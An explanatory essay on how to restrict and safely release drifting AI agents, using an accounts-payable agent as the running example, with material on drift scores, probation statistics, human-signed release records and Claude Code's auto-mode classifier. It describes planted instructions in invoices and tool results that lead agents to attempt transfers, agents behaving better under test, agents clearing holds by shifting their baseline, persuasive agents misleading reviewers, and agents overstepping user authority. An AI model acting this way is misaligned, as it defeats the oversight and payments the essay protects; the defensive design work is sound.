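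Quarantining an agent by mistake wastes a lot of work, because the agent has to go through all of this testing again. Narayanan and Nagaraj give this as a reason for having a person review moderate scores first. Their simulation covers detection and quarantine but not the return to work.

A test can also miss faults because of what it measures. One of Weber and Taneja's checks compares a script's sequence of tool calls with that of a trusted version but ignores the values in those calls. They gave their system 80 deliberately awkward database questions. It answered 50, 13 of them incorrectly, and the check could not have caught 11 of those errors at any setting. In nine of the 13, the system chose the right query but filled in the wrong value. The equivalent error for the accounts-payable agent would be to follow every payment step correctly but send the money to the wrong account.

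Agents are also inconsistent, so passing a test once is weak evidence. When Weber and Taneja gave four language models the same 42 questions three times each, a model's three answers didn't all match on 38% to 74% of the questions, depending on the model. Some of the differing answers may still have been correct. An important test should run several times and check the effect of the agent's actions, such as which account would receive the money.

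A more serious problem is an agent that behaves well only during tests. A language model may respond to signs of a test, such as invented vendor names, round amounts or an unusually empty inbox, by acting more carefully than it does in real work, even with no intention to deceive. The difference may also come from the setup, because a test that starts in a new session leaves out the long history in which the drift arose.

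Replaying real invoices from past months makes the tests harder to recognise. Keeping some tests secret also helps, particularly if people adjust the agent's instructions until it passes. Weber and Taneja hide about a quarter of their reference cases from the process that generates new scripts. If a script passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones, they suspect that process. An agent may still behave differently at work than in the tests, so some live actions are still necessary.

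### Why one successful action is not enough

The software circuit breaker is a well-known way to resume live operation after a failure. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), which applies it to the tools an agent calls, credits the pattern to Nygard (2007). The names of its states come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that requests can flow:

| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
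|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go to the tool as usual | The tool fails |
| Open | They go to other tools | A cooldown ends |
| Half-open | One goes to the tool as a probe | Success closes the breaker and failure reopens it |

The cooldown prevents repeated switching when a tool keeps failing and recovering. After a successful probe, the system gradually increases the tool's share of traffic over several successful calls, so that a sudden load doesn't overwhelm it.

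One correct action is weak evidence that an agent has recovered, because a drifted agent still gets most actions right. An operator can learn more from one probe of a server, because a server that is down fails almost every request. In the worked score, 85% of the drifted agent's actions were something other than a change of bank details, compared with 99% in the baseline. A recovered agent is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as the drifted one to take a single action other than a change of bank details, but nearly 100 times as likely to take thirty in a row.

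A server can recover while a circuit breaker is blocking requests to it, for example because the load falls or an engineer restarts it. But waiting doesn't change an agent's context, which is the text that the program sends to the model at each step. If the drift began with an invoice that contained an instruction to change a vendor's bank details, the model will read that instruction again at its next step, however long the agent has been blocked.

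In Fernandez's demonstration with a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the result of a weather look-up contained a planted instruction to transfer money. The model attempted the transfer, and the protocol denied it. The next look-up returned the same instruction, and the model tried again. The third denial blocked a legitimate $50 transfer and started a five-minute cooldown. When the cooldown ended, both copies of the planted instruction would still have been in the conversation unless something had removed them.

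### Clean contexts and earlier checkpoints

Starting a new session with an empty context removes a planted instruction from the agent's history. The invoice that contained it is still in the inbox, where the new session may read it again, and any notes the agent saved to long-term memory also remain. If the drift came from a new model version or badly worded instructions, the restarted agent will probably drift in the same way. The operator therefore has to find the cause as well as restart the agent.

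*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) requires a recovery system to identify the cause of the drift and the exact step at which it began, using only information available at the time. The system must also be immune to the drift, because text that misled the agent could otherwise mislead the system too. Asking the restricted agent to diagnose itself, or to write a summary for the next session, does not meet this requirement.

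The paper also warns that resetting an agent's message history doesn't reset its environment. Any bank details the agent changed stay changed, and its scheduled payments stay in the queue. Ideally, a recovery system would correct reversible actions and refer irreversible ones to a person with enough context to decide what to do. The operator should also give the new session a list of paid invoices from the payment software.

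Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's context, preserves more of its work. This helps only if the checkpoint predates the cause of the drift. If the agent switches overnight to the mix in the worked score, the score passes 0.07 after about 91 actions, so a checkpoint from 50 actions before the hold would restore an agent that had already drifted. With gradual drift, there may be no clear point to return to.

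The checkpoint also has to work. Before relying on one as a fallback, Weber and Taneja confirm that it still runs with its original model, instructions, tool definitions and data sources. An old checkpoint might call a payment tool whose arguments have since changed.

After a restart, the gate should empty the score's window, because the actions in it came from a session that is no longer running. It shouldn't treat the empty window as a score of zero, or a restart would let the agent skip the rest of the process.

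### How much 30 clean actions prove

During probation, the agent takes a limited number of live actions and someone checks each one. Suppose it breaks its rules in a share p of its actions and the actions are independent. The chance that n actions contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for 30 actions or more.

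| Actions without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Time at 30 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Under an hour of an 8-hour day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3–4 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 days |

An agent that completes thirty actions without a violation could still have a violation rate of nearly 10%. Thirty clean actions can rule out severe drift, but an agent with a violation rate of 1% would pass this test about three times in four.

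The bound assumes that the reviewer catches every violation. If the reviewer misses half of them at random, the bound doubles, to about 20% after 30 actions. Catching them may take some work. To spot split invoices, for example, the reviewer would have to compare the payments with the original invoices.

The actions also need to be reasonably independent and varied. Thirty payments from one batch are closer to one trial than to thirty. Thirty ordinary actions have a 74% chance of including no change of bank details, so the finance department could add some of these changes to the probation tasks and approve each one before it runs.

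Limiting an agent to low-risk tasks makes probation safer but can make it less informative. If the agent may only read invoices, it can't do much damage, but the reviewer learns nothing about how it makes payments. Its drift score would also rise, reaching 0.24 when the window contained only invoice readings, and the gate would restrict the agent for doing only what its probation allows. Either this kind of probation needs its own baseline, or the gate must score every action the agent proposes and run only some of them.

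### Two published recovery rules

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* avoids the missing-evidence problem for minor faults by letting the agent continue. Breaking a hard rule immediately breaches the agent's contract, but an agent that breaks soft rules has time to recover. Soft compliance is the share of soft rules the agent meets at a given step, and δ is the shortfall the operator tolerates. Whenever soft compliance drops below 1 − δ, it must return to at least that level within k steps. The agent must meet this condition throughout a session with at least a stated probability.

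This works for mistakes that the agent can repair, such as a missing confirmation email. But it sets a low standard for recovery, because one compliant step is enough. With k set to 3, an agent could fall short in three of every four steps and still meet the condition. An agent can also meet it with a repair that comes too late to matter, such as looking up a vendor after paying it.

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, deals with missing information more directly. The system denies an action if the facts show that the agent lacks authority for it, and halts if the facts are missing or too uncertain to tell. For example, a transfer halts if the uncertainty about the recipient's risk is 0.35 and the limit is 0.20. A recovery loop then begins:

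1. Identify the missing facts.
2. Have the drift monitor direct data collection towards them.
3. Collect more information or narrow the scope of the action. If neither works, return to the last consistent state.
4. Check again whether the agent has authority to act.
5. Resume if it does. If the facts are still missing, stay halted or escalate.

Fernandez proves that the system eventually leaves the halt if the missing facts become available and conditions stay stable long enough for a new check. The halt may end in a denial, because the facts may be unfavourable.

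A full hold until the missing fact arrives suits a transfer that is waiting for a bank's reply. For a drifting agent, the missing fact is how it behaves now, and a full hold prevents the behaviour that would show this. Narrowing the agent's scope is the most useful step in this case, because it lets the agent produce some new behaviour. Returning to the last consistent state is less reliable, because records can still be consistent after a fraudulent change of bank details.

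Fernandez acknowledges that a system could stay halted indefinitely or switch rapidly between halting and acting. The paper reports no experiments and leaves testing in real deployments to future work.

### From hold to normal work

For the accounts-payable agent, a workable route back would use tests and simulated work first, then live actions:

| State | What the agent may do | What ends the state |
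|---|---|---|
| Normal | Anything the ordinary checks allow | A score above 0.07 leads to a hold |
| Held | No live actions. After a restart, it processes past invoices with simulated tools | The operator removes the cause, the agent passes its tests, and 100 new proposals score 0.03 or less. Probation follows |
| Probation | Live work, one action at a time, with a low payment limit and a check of every action | 30 clean actions and a score of 0.03 or less lead back to normal work. A violation or a score above 0.07 leads to a hold |
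| Normal | Anything the ordinary checks allow, with a later review of the next 270 actions | A violation in those 270 actions, or a score above 0.07 at any time, leads to a hold |

Moving from one state to the next may also require a person's decision. The 100 simulated proposals come first because a full window at 0.03 or less is already good evidence of recovery. The 270 reviewed actions bring the total to 300, which lowers the upper bound on the violation rate from about 10% to 1%. Reviewing these actions afterwards lets the agent work at full speed, but the finance department may discover a bad payment only after the money has left.

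A relapse should have stricter consequences than a first hold. An agent that breaks its rules in 10% of its actions has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 actions without a violation. If it could try again after every failure, it would have a 58% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Failed attempts last only about nine actions on average, so an automatic system could run through all 20 in fewer than 200 actions.

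The agent should therefore get one automatic attempt. If it breaks a rule or its score exceeds 0.07 during probation or the 270 actions that follow, the gate restricts it again and a person decides whether it may have another attempt. A second probation should be longer, perhaps 100 actions, and should include the type of task that caused the relapse. The number of attempts, like the restriction, has to stay linked to the agent's identity through every restart.

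## When a person must clear the hold

A low score and a clean set of tests can make the accounts-payable agent eligible for release, but the operator has to decide whether the gate then lifts the hold automatically or a person must lift it. A hold that requires a person is a latch, meaning it stays on after its cause has gone until someone deliberately releases it.

### Acknowledging and releasing

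Safety shutdowns in process plants often latch. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, the shutdown system closes the feed valve, and the pressure falls because the valve is closed. The low reading is then poor evidence that the original fault is gone, so many plants keep the valve shut until an operator resets the shutdown system. Resetting it often only permits a restart, just as releasing a machine's emergency-stop button doesn't start the machine.

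Acknowledging an alarm is a separate step in these plants. It silences the horn and shows colleagues that someone is dealing with the problem, but the valve stays shut. An agent's hold needs the same separation. An acknowledgement records that a named person has seen the hold and its evidence, but the agent cannot act again until the hold is released. Under AWS guidance, software isolates an agent automatically, but more than one person must authorise its return, which helps prevent a premature restart.

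Using one button to both acknowledge the alert and release the agent causes problems. Suppose the gate stops the agent at 0.081 at 5:50 on a Friday evening, after its run of changes to bank details. The finance manager's phone buzzes every ten minutes until the manager taps "OK". If that tap also releases the agent, it can pay the vendors whose details it just changed before anyone checks the new accounts. The log will show that the manager approved the restart, even though they only wanted to stop the buzzing. A manager who knows what the button does may not tap it, and then colleagues can't tell whether anyone is looking into the problem.

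### Claude Code's denial limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a milder version of the combined button. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. One click therefore both allows the action and ends the closer supervision. This matters less than it would for a drift hold, because the classifier keeps checking actions afterward.

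Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total count of blocks lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches its limit and triggers a prompt. An agent that repeatedly had two actions blocked and then one allowed would never reach the limit of three consecutive blocks, but it would reach the total limit of 20 on its 29th action. Users can't change either limit.

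In some runs, such as when a script starts Claude Code overnight, there is nobody to ask. If one of these runs reaches a limit, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a stricter rule that ended the whole process. The newer rule wastes less work, but it also gives the agent all night to find a dangerous route that the classifier misses. That rule would be a poor fit for the accounts-payable agent, whose hold should stay in place until morning.

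### The case for a person

Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, which is a good reason to ask the user. The argument for giving a person the release of a drift hold is broader:

1. A low score doesn't show that the cause of the drift is gone.
2. A person may know relevant facts that the score leaves out.
3. If the restart goes wrong, someone has to answer for it.

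A fraudulent invoice left in the inbox can restart the drift even after the score has fallen to 0.03. By itself, this is only a reason to improve the tests and look for the cause, and software could do some of that.

A stronger reason to require a person is that people may know things the system doesn't. The finance staff may know that a takeover brought the 200 new vendors, or that a vendor phoned to complain about a missing payment. Someone in finance should therefore decide whether to release the hold, rather than an on-call engineer who knows only the software.

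Someone has to answer for the restart, which is a reason to record who approved the release, but recording a name doesn't ensure that the person decides carefully. If the manager signs without reading, the company knows whom to blame but has still lost the money.

Requiring a person to clear the hold can delay the agent's release. If nobody can release the agent between Friday evening and 9:00 on Monday, it is idle for more than 63 hours. If the agent pays invoices, the company may lose little, because an employee can pay the urgent ones by hand. A trading agent with unhedged positions can't wait that long, so its operator needs a rota of people authorized to release it. Releasing an agent automatically when nobody answers would remove the delay, but it would also turn the latch into a cooldown.

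### Approval by habit

A person who is available may still approve without checking the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

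Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the study placed the command at random, part of the difference may come from the kinds of testers or tasks that reached 50 prompts.

The testers also had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. The company's data on real users support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

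Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who use each one.

For a held agent, the most relevant figure may be that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Deciding whether to release an agent is more like reviewing a plan if holds are rare, but more like answering a permission prompt if the reviewer deals with several false holds a day. The experiment also used commands whose danger was visible in the text, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could tell that a series of changes to bank details resulted from a takeover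 it had no information about.

Weber and Taneja want a person to authorise each script that takes over an agent's work, but they call this reliance on people a bet that can fail. They would therefore record how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a change and how often they open the evidence. If reviewers approve changes in seconds without opening the evidence, and reject none in a quarter, the system no longer processes new scripts unattended. Their experiments don't test this.

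If every request in a quarter was sound, it is hard to tell from the lack of rejections whether the reviewer checked them carefully. The finance department could test this by occasionally sending the reviewer a fake release request with an obvious fault, set up so that approving it releases nothing.

### Who may loosen a restriction

Weber and Taneja's system can take work away from a script without anyone's permission, but only a person can give it more. An agent never sets its own level of autonomy. Anthropic applies a similar rule in auto mode. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message, even if Claude judges that the review is complete.

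For payments, this difference in treatment is reasonable because a needless restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken release. The agent can't be allowed to lift the restriction itself, because an invoice with a planted instruction could also contain the sentence "Finance has completed its review".

One drawback is that restrictions accumulate. If every false alarm leaves a limit that only a person can remove, and nobody reviews them, the agent gradually becomes unable to do its job.

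A restriction must also last until someone lifts it. Claude Code's classifier rereads the user's instructions from the conversation at each check, so a restriction stated there can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends adding a deny rule to the settings. The accounts-payable latch should likewise be kept in the gate's storage, outside the agent's history.

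### A new baseline can clear a hold

An agent that can't lift its own hold could still escape by changing its baseline. In the worked score, 15 of the agent's last 100 actions were changes of bank details, and the score was 0.081. Mixing those 100 actions into the baseline lowers the score:

| Share of the new baseline that comes from the drifted mix | Score of the last 100 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.081 |
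| One-third | 0.028 |
| Half | 0.015 |
| All | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. When a third of the baseline comes from drifted behaviour, the score is already below the clearing level of 0.03. If the whole baseline comes from drifted behaviour, the agent's original mix scores 0.081, because the divergence is the same in both directions, and the gate would restrict the agent for going back to normal.

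This can happen by accident if a rolling baseline updates on schedule during a hold, so the gate should suspend updates until the hold ends. A new baseline is sometimes appropriate, as with the 200 new vendors, but someone who knows about the change should approve it. That approval should be separate from the decision to release the hold, because an agent with a legitimate new task may still have taken recent actions that weren't legitimate.

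*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for running teams of agents that resets some of its baselines automatically. Language models act as judges and score the agents' work. A monitor uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each judge's recent scores with a baseline, called the reference distribution. A judge whose divergence exceeds 0.877 temporarily loses its vote. If at least half the judges drift at once, the system resets the reference distributions from a held-out evaluation set.

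Using a held-out set is better than copying the judges' recent scores into the reference. But Bhardwaj doesn't specify whose scores on that set form the new reference. If the drifted judges score the set again, the new reference includes their drift and the alarm clears. Using stored scores that people have approved would avoid this.

The system also responds less strictly as the problem spreads. If one judge in five drifts, it loses its vote, but if three drift, the system resets the reference instead. That makes sense if the work itself has changed, but if the judges share a fault, such as a bad model update, a reset could hide it. The number of drifting judges doesn't show which has happened, so this is a good point to ask a person. In the system's smaller operating mode, which allows at most two judges, a single drifting judge is at least half the panel.

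Agents may rarely reach the threshold of 0.877. The accounts-payable agent would score only 0.69 even if it did nothing but schedule payments. If the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms, it can't exceed 0.693, so the rule would never trigger. Bhardwaj reports no results for the reset. The judges' scoring criteria are better protected because they stay fixed until a person approves a change. The reference distributions should have the same protection.

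### The Accountability Proof Block

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez forbids the system to change its own baseline while it runs. When a halt persists, only a signed record, called an Accountability Proof Block, can resolve it. The record has three parts:

| Part | Contents | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| System evidence | The drift score, the time, the cause, a unique event number, and fingerprints of the baseline and the action history | The system |
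| Human decision | The person's identity, the decision, the reasons and the scope | The person |
| Signature | A cryptographic signature that covers both other parts | Whoever holds the person's private key |

The fingerprints are short codes computed from the data, so if the data is changed later, it no longer matches them. The signature covers both the evidence and the decision, so changing either makes the signature invalid.

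The person can choose one of three outcomes. "Resume" lets the agent resume once within the stated scope, "deny" permanently bars the action, and "recalibrate" is the only permitted way to change the baseline. The finance manager would choose "resume" if the changes to bank details were a one-off update, "deny" if they were fraudulent, and "recalibrate" if registering vendors had become a regular part of the agent's job. A manager who needs more time can delay signing, and the agent stays halted.

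Before accepting the record, the software runs five checks:

1. The signature matches the registered key of the person named.
2. That person is on the register.
3. The person still had authority at the time of the halt.
4. The evidence is recent.
5. Nobody has used the event number before.

The event number prevents anyone from reusing one release to free the agent again. When Fernandez submitted the same record 1,000 times, the software accepted it only once with this check, but every time without it. Fernandez also tried nine kinds of tampering, forgery and reuse on 200 records each, and the software caught every attempt. These results show that the software applies standard cryptography correctly.

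The check for recent evidence could cause difficulties in practice, because evidence expired after five minutes in the tests. A manager who opens Friday's hold on Monday would need new evidence, then have five minutes to read it and sign. It would be better if the manager could read without a time limit and the system generated new evidence at signing, with a warning if anything had changed.

Fernandez says the record establishes accountability but doesn't control access. A manager, or a thief with the manager's key, can sign a fraudulent release. Fernandez's proof that every halt is resolved doesn't cover cases such as an unreachable signing device. A separate proof limits how long it takes to assemble the evidence, but not how long the person takes to decide.

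### Release by several people

Fernandez also describes a version of the record that requires signatures from several people, which makes a stolen key less useful. Fernandez ran seven scenarios 1,000 times each, with up to three signers. The software accepted complete sets of valid signatures and rejected sets that were too small, included a forgery or listed the same person twice. None of the scenarios included signers who disagreed.

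Extra signers do less to prevent approval by habit. Suppose that each signer refuses a bad release 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and that signers decide independently:

| Signatures required | Chance that a bad release goes through |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 86% |
| 2 of 2 | 75% |
| 2 of 3 | 95% |
| 3 of 3 | 64% |

Requiring two signatures out of three is worse than relying on one person, because the release can go ahead despite one refusal. The two-signature rule still protects against a single stolen key. To guard against careless approval as well, the finance department should let any refusal block the release. Even then the figures may be optimistic, since people may read less carefully when they know someone else has signed or will sign.

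### Simulated decisions

In Fernandez's ten simulated runs, 1,800 of the 3,812 halts needed a signed decision, but a program made all of these decisions rather than a person. It compared the drift score with two levels and signed on behalf of one fictional person, Alice. It chose "resume" below the lower level, "deny" between the two, and "recalibrate" at or above the upper level.

| Levels | Resume | Deny | Recalibrate |
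|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.32 | 1,037 | 727 | 36 |

The test shows that the software can produce a valid record for every persistent halt in the simulation. It provides no evidence about human judgement, such as how long people would take or how often they would release an agent that was still drifting. Each policy produced 3,812 halts, although one denied 727 requests and recalibrated 36 times. This suggests the decisions had no effect on what the simulated agent did next.

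Using such a policy on a real agent would be dangerous. It gives new baselines to the agents that have drifted furthest, and a new baseline can clear a hold without any change in the agent's behaviour. If an operator automated the signing, the records would also attribute decisions to a manager who had never seen them, and the signatures would prove only that something had used the manager's key.

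### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require more than a signature for high-risk AI systems. Its general rule, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, is that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the more specific requirements, including that overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations.

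The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces more of the wording. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. The article contains no general procedure for restarting a system. Its closest equivalent to requiring several people to clear a hold is a rule that, with some exceptions, two competent people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

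*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The low refusal rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment may be an example of bias with these causes. Warning reviewers about automation bias wouldn't reduce the number of prompts they have to answer.

These requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates the amendments, still includes the oversight requirement. Paying invoices is probably not a high-risk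 use, so Article 14 is unlikely to cover the accounts-payable agent even after those dates.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A message that reads "Drift score 0.081. Release?" gives the finance manager nothing to judge. The system evidence in Fernandez's record adds little for this purpose, because fingerprints can prove which records existed but don't show what was in them. The manager needs to see the records themselves:

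| Question | What to show for the hold at 0.081 |
|---|---|
| Why did the gate stop the agent? | Changes of bank details rose from 1% to 15% of actions and account for about two-thirds of the score |
| What did the agent do? | Every change, with the old and new account and the document that prompted it |
| What could still happen? | Queued payments to the new accounts, and any work passed to subagents |
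| What was the cause, and is it gone? | For example, a fraudulent invoice, and proof that it is no longer in the inbox or the agent's context |
| Has the baseline changed? | Its date, who approved it and the score against the original |
| How has the agent behaved since? | Its test results and its 100 scored proposals |
| What would the release allow? | The permitted actions, the payment limit and an end date |

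This information should come from the gate, the payment software and the vendors. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the text its classifier reads, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of tool calls, the classifier was worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A persuasive agent could mislead a person too, so the manager should see its explanation last, if at all.

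The release also needs precise wording. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its authority. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's earlier consent as covering more than it did. "Pay the 12 queued invoices, only to accounts that haven't changed since 1 September" leaves much less room for this mistake than "Resume payments".

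The manager should also have to write down the cause of the drift before the release takes effect. If the manager can't identify one, the agent should stay on hold or, at most, return to probation.

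## What false holds cost and how to reduce them

A proper review takes time, and often the agent under review has done nothing wrong. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, each being one agent's run at one task, and the agent is drifting in five of them. The gate holds 90% of the drifting sessions and mistakenly holds 2% of the others.

| | Drifting | Not drifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
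| Held | 4.5 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| Not held | 0.5 | 975.1 | 975.6 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The gate holds about 24 sessions a day, and only 18% of them are drifting. Normal sessions outnumber drifting ones by 199 to one, so even a small error rate among normal sessions produces far more holds than the five drifting sessions can.

Better detection barely raises the share of holds that are correct. If the gate caught all five drifting sessions, the share would rise from 18% to 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. The share also rises when drift is more common. With the original gate and 50 drifting sessions a day instead of five, it would be about 70%. Since there are no good figures for how often agents drift, an operator can't calculate the share in advance and has to count correct and false holds.

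### Repeated checks

The 2% in this example applies to a whole session. A rate for a single window is a different quantity, because a long-running agent passes through many windows and each one is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% rate per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent windows is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

For the accounts-payable agent, 20 separate windows of 100 actions are 2,000 actions, or about 67 days of work at 30 actions a day.

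Overlapping windows can lower or raise the chance of a false alarm. Twenty readings taken one action apart share most of their data, so the chance that at least one is a false alarm is much closer to 5% than to 64%. But a gate that takes a reading after every one of the 2,000 actions covers the 20 separate windows and every window in between, so its chance of a false alarm is higher than 64%. A rough calculation puts it above 90%.

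To keep the overall chance of a false hold at 5% across 20 separate windows, the operator would need a false-hold rate of about 0.26% per window. If the gate takes a reading after every action, it is easier to simulate whole runs of 2,000 actions from the baseline, record each run's highest score, and set the trigger level at the score that only 5% of runs exceed.

The accounts-payable agent's trigger level is well above the range of random variation, so nearly all of its false holds will come from real changes in legitimate work. Stricter statistical tests won't prevent those holds.

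### Legitimate changes in the work

The month-end batch described earlier is one such change. The agent does this work every month, but it does more at once than expected from the baseline.

A new tool has a similar effect. Suppose the company starts paying foreign suppliers and gives the agent a currency converter. The baseline contains no conversions, so each one counts heavily toward the score. If conversions make up 14 of the last 100 actions and the rest keep their usual proportions, the score is 0.074 and the gate stops the agent for using the new tool.

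An update to an agent's model can change its behaviour without any decision by the institution using it. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent that passed validation yesterday may be running on different model weights today. Their design checks the provider's software interface for new versions, so the institution learns of an update from the version number instead of a rise in drift scores.

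These causes also affect many agents at once, so the company's average of about 20 false holds a day may conceal a handful on most days and a few hundred at the end of the month or on the morning after a model update. These surges will most affect the people who review holds.

### What a false hold costs

If the gate wrongly refuses one payment, the agent can propose it again with better information, or an employee can pay that invoice. A false hold also stops every later payment and all the reading and look-ups in between. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports a warning from the security company Check Point that a stopped agent may leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half finished.

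A false hold can also delay other agents. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, one failed agent blocked six that depended on it, so falsely holding that agent for an hour would have wasted seven agent-hours.

One reason Anthropic gives for letting Claude continue after a block in Claude Code's auto mode is that a mistaken block then usually requires only a retry. Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. By Anthropic's measurements, the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a rule that ended the session at the first block would stop about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions.

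### When a hold is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent is drifting, given everything the gate knows. C is the cost of a false hold, and L is the loss that a correct hold prevents, after subtracting the cost of the hold itself. Holding an agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the hold is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Letting it continue has an expected cost of pL. Holding is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

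p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a false hold on a payment agent costs $300 in review time and late payments, and a correct one prevents an average loss of $20,000. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes a research agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. Suppose a false hold early in a run like that costs $800 in lost time, and a correct one saves $400 of wasted computing. All four amounts are invented.

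| | Payment agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false hold (C) | $300 | $800 |
| Loss a hold prevents (L) | $20,000 | $400 |
| Hold if the probability of drift exceeds | 1.5% | 67% |
| How many times likelier an alarm must be in a drifting session than in a normal one | 3 | 400 |

The last row assumes that five sessions in 1,000 are drifting. The example gate raises an alarm in 90% of drifting sessions and 2% of other sessions, so an alarm is 45 times as likely when a session is drifting. That is more than enough to justify holding the payment agent, and the company should accept that more than four in five of those holds will be false. For the research agent, the same alarm should send the engineer a message and let the agent keep working.

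The research agent's L is low only if the agent can't do damage outside its own workspace. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which might also have seemed low-risk. If the research agent has internet access or can find credentials, its L may be much larger than the payment agent's.

The rule also needs a probability, and a drift score isn't one. The 18% in the example is an average over all alarms. The probability is probably higher than that for a score of 0.3 and lower for a score of 0.071, but we can only estimate how much from reviewed cases.

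### The review backlog

C rises when held agents have to wait for a reviewer. At 24.4 holds a day and 30 minutes per review, the reviews take about 12 hours a day. One reviewer working eight hours a day can complete 16, so the backlog grows by more than eight holds a day and reaches about 170 after 20 working days.

Having just enough capacity isn't sufficient either, because holds arrive at irregular times and some take longer to review than others. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely, a standard estimate of the average time from hold to decision is

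W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews one person can complete in a day and λ is the number of new holds. At 15 minutes per review, μ is 32 and W is about an hour of working time. At 19 minutes, μ is just over 25 and W is more than a full working day. Four extra minutes of reading per case therefore make the average wait about nine times as long.

Holds take longer to clear when many arrive at once. If month-end adds 100 holds in one day, a reviewer who takes 15 minutes per case and has time for only 7.6 extra cases a day needs about 13 working days to catch up.

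If such delays raised the payment agent's C from $300 to $3,000, the rule would justify a hold only when the probability of drift was above 13%. The average alarm, at 18%, would still qualify, but many weaker ones would not. The formula also leaves out the effect on reviewers, who are likely to approve cases faster and less carefully when 100 are waiting.

### Harmless reads and a denied transfer

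Some false denials happen because a gate adds together unrelated activities. Fernandez found this fault in the original version of the Agent Control Protocol, which scores each request and denies any that scores 70 points or more.

In experiment 7, a simulated agent with no history requested a transfer involving a sensitive account. The request scored 50, which sends it to a person for review. In a second run, the agent first read public data 11 times, and the protocol approved each read with a score of zero. The same transfer then scored 70, and the protocol denied it. The extra 20 points came from a rule against more than ten requests in 60 seconds, which counted all the agent's requests together. An accounts-payable agent that read 11 invoices in a minute and then tried to pay one could trigger the same rule.

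Experiment 8 repeated the sequence with a new version that keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. The transfer scored 50 again. When the agent instead made 11 requests of one kind, the last scored 85 and both versions denied it, so the change didn't weaken the rule against repetition.

| Situation | Original version | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer with no history | 50, review | 50, review |
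| Transfer after 11 unrelated reads | 70, denied | 50, review |
| Eleventh repeat of one kind of request | 85, denied | 85, denied |

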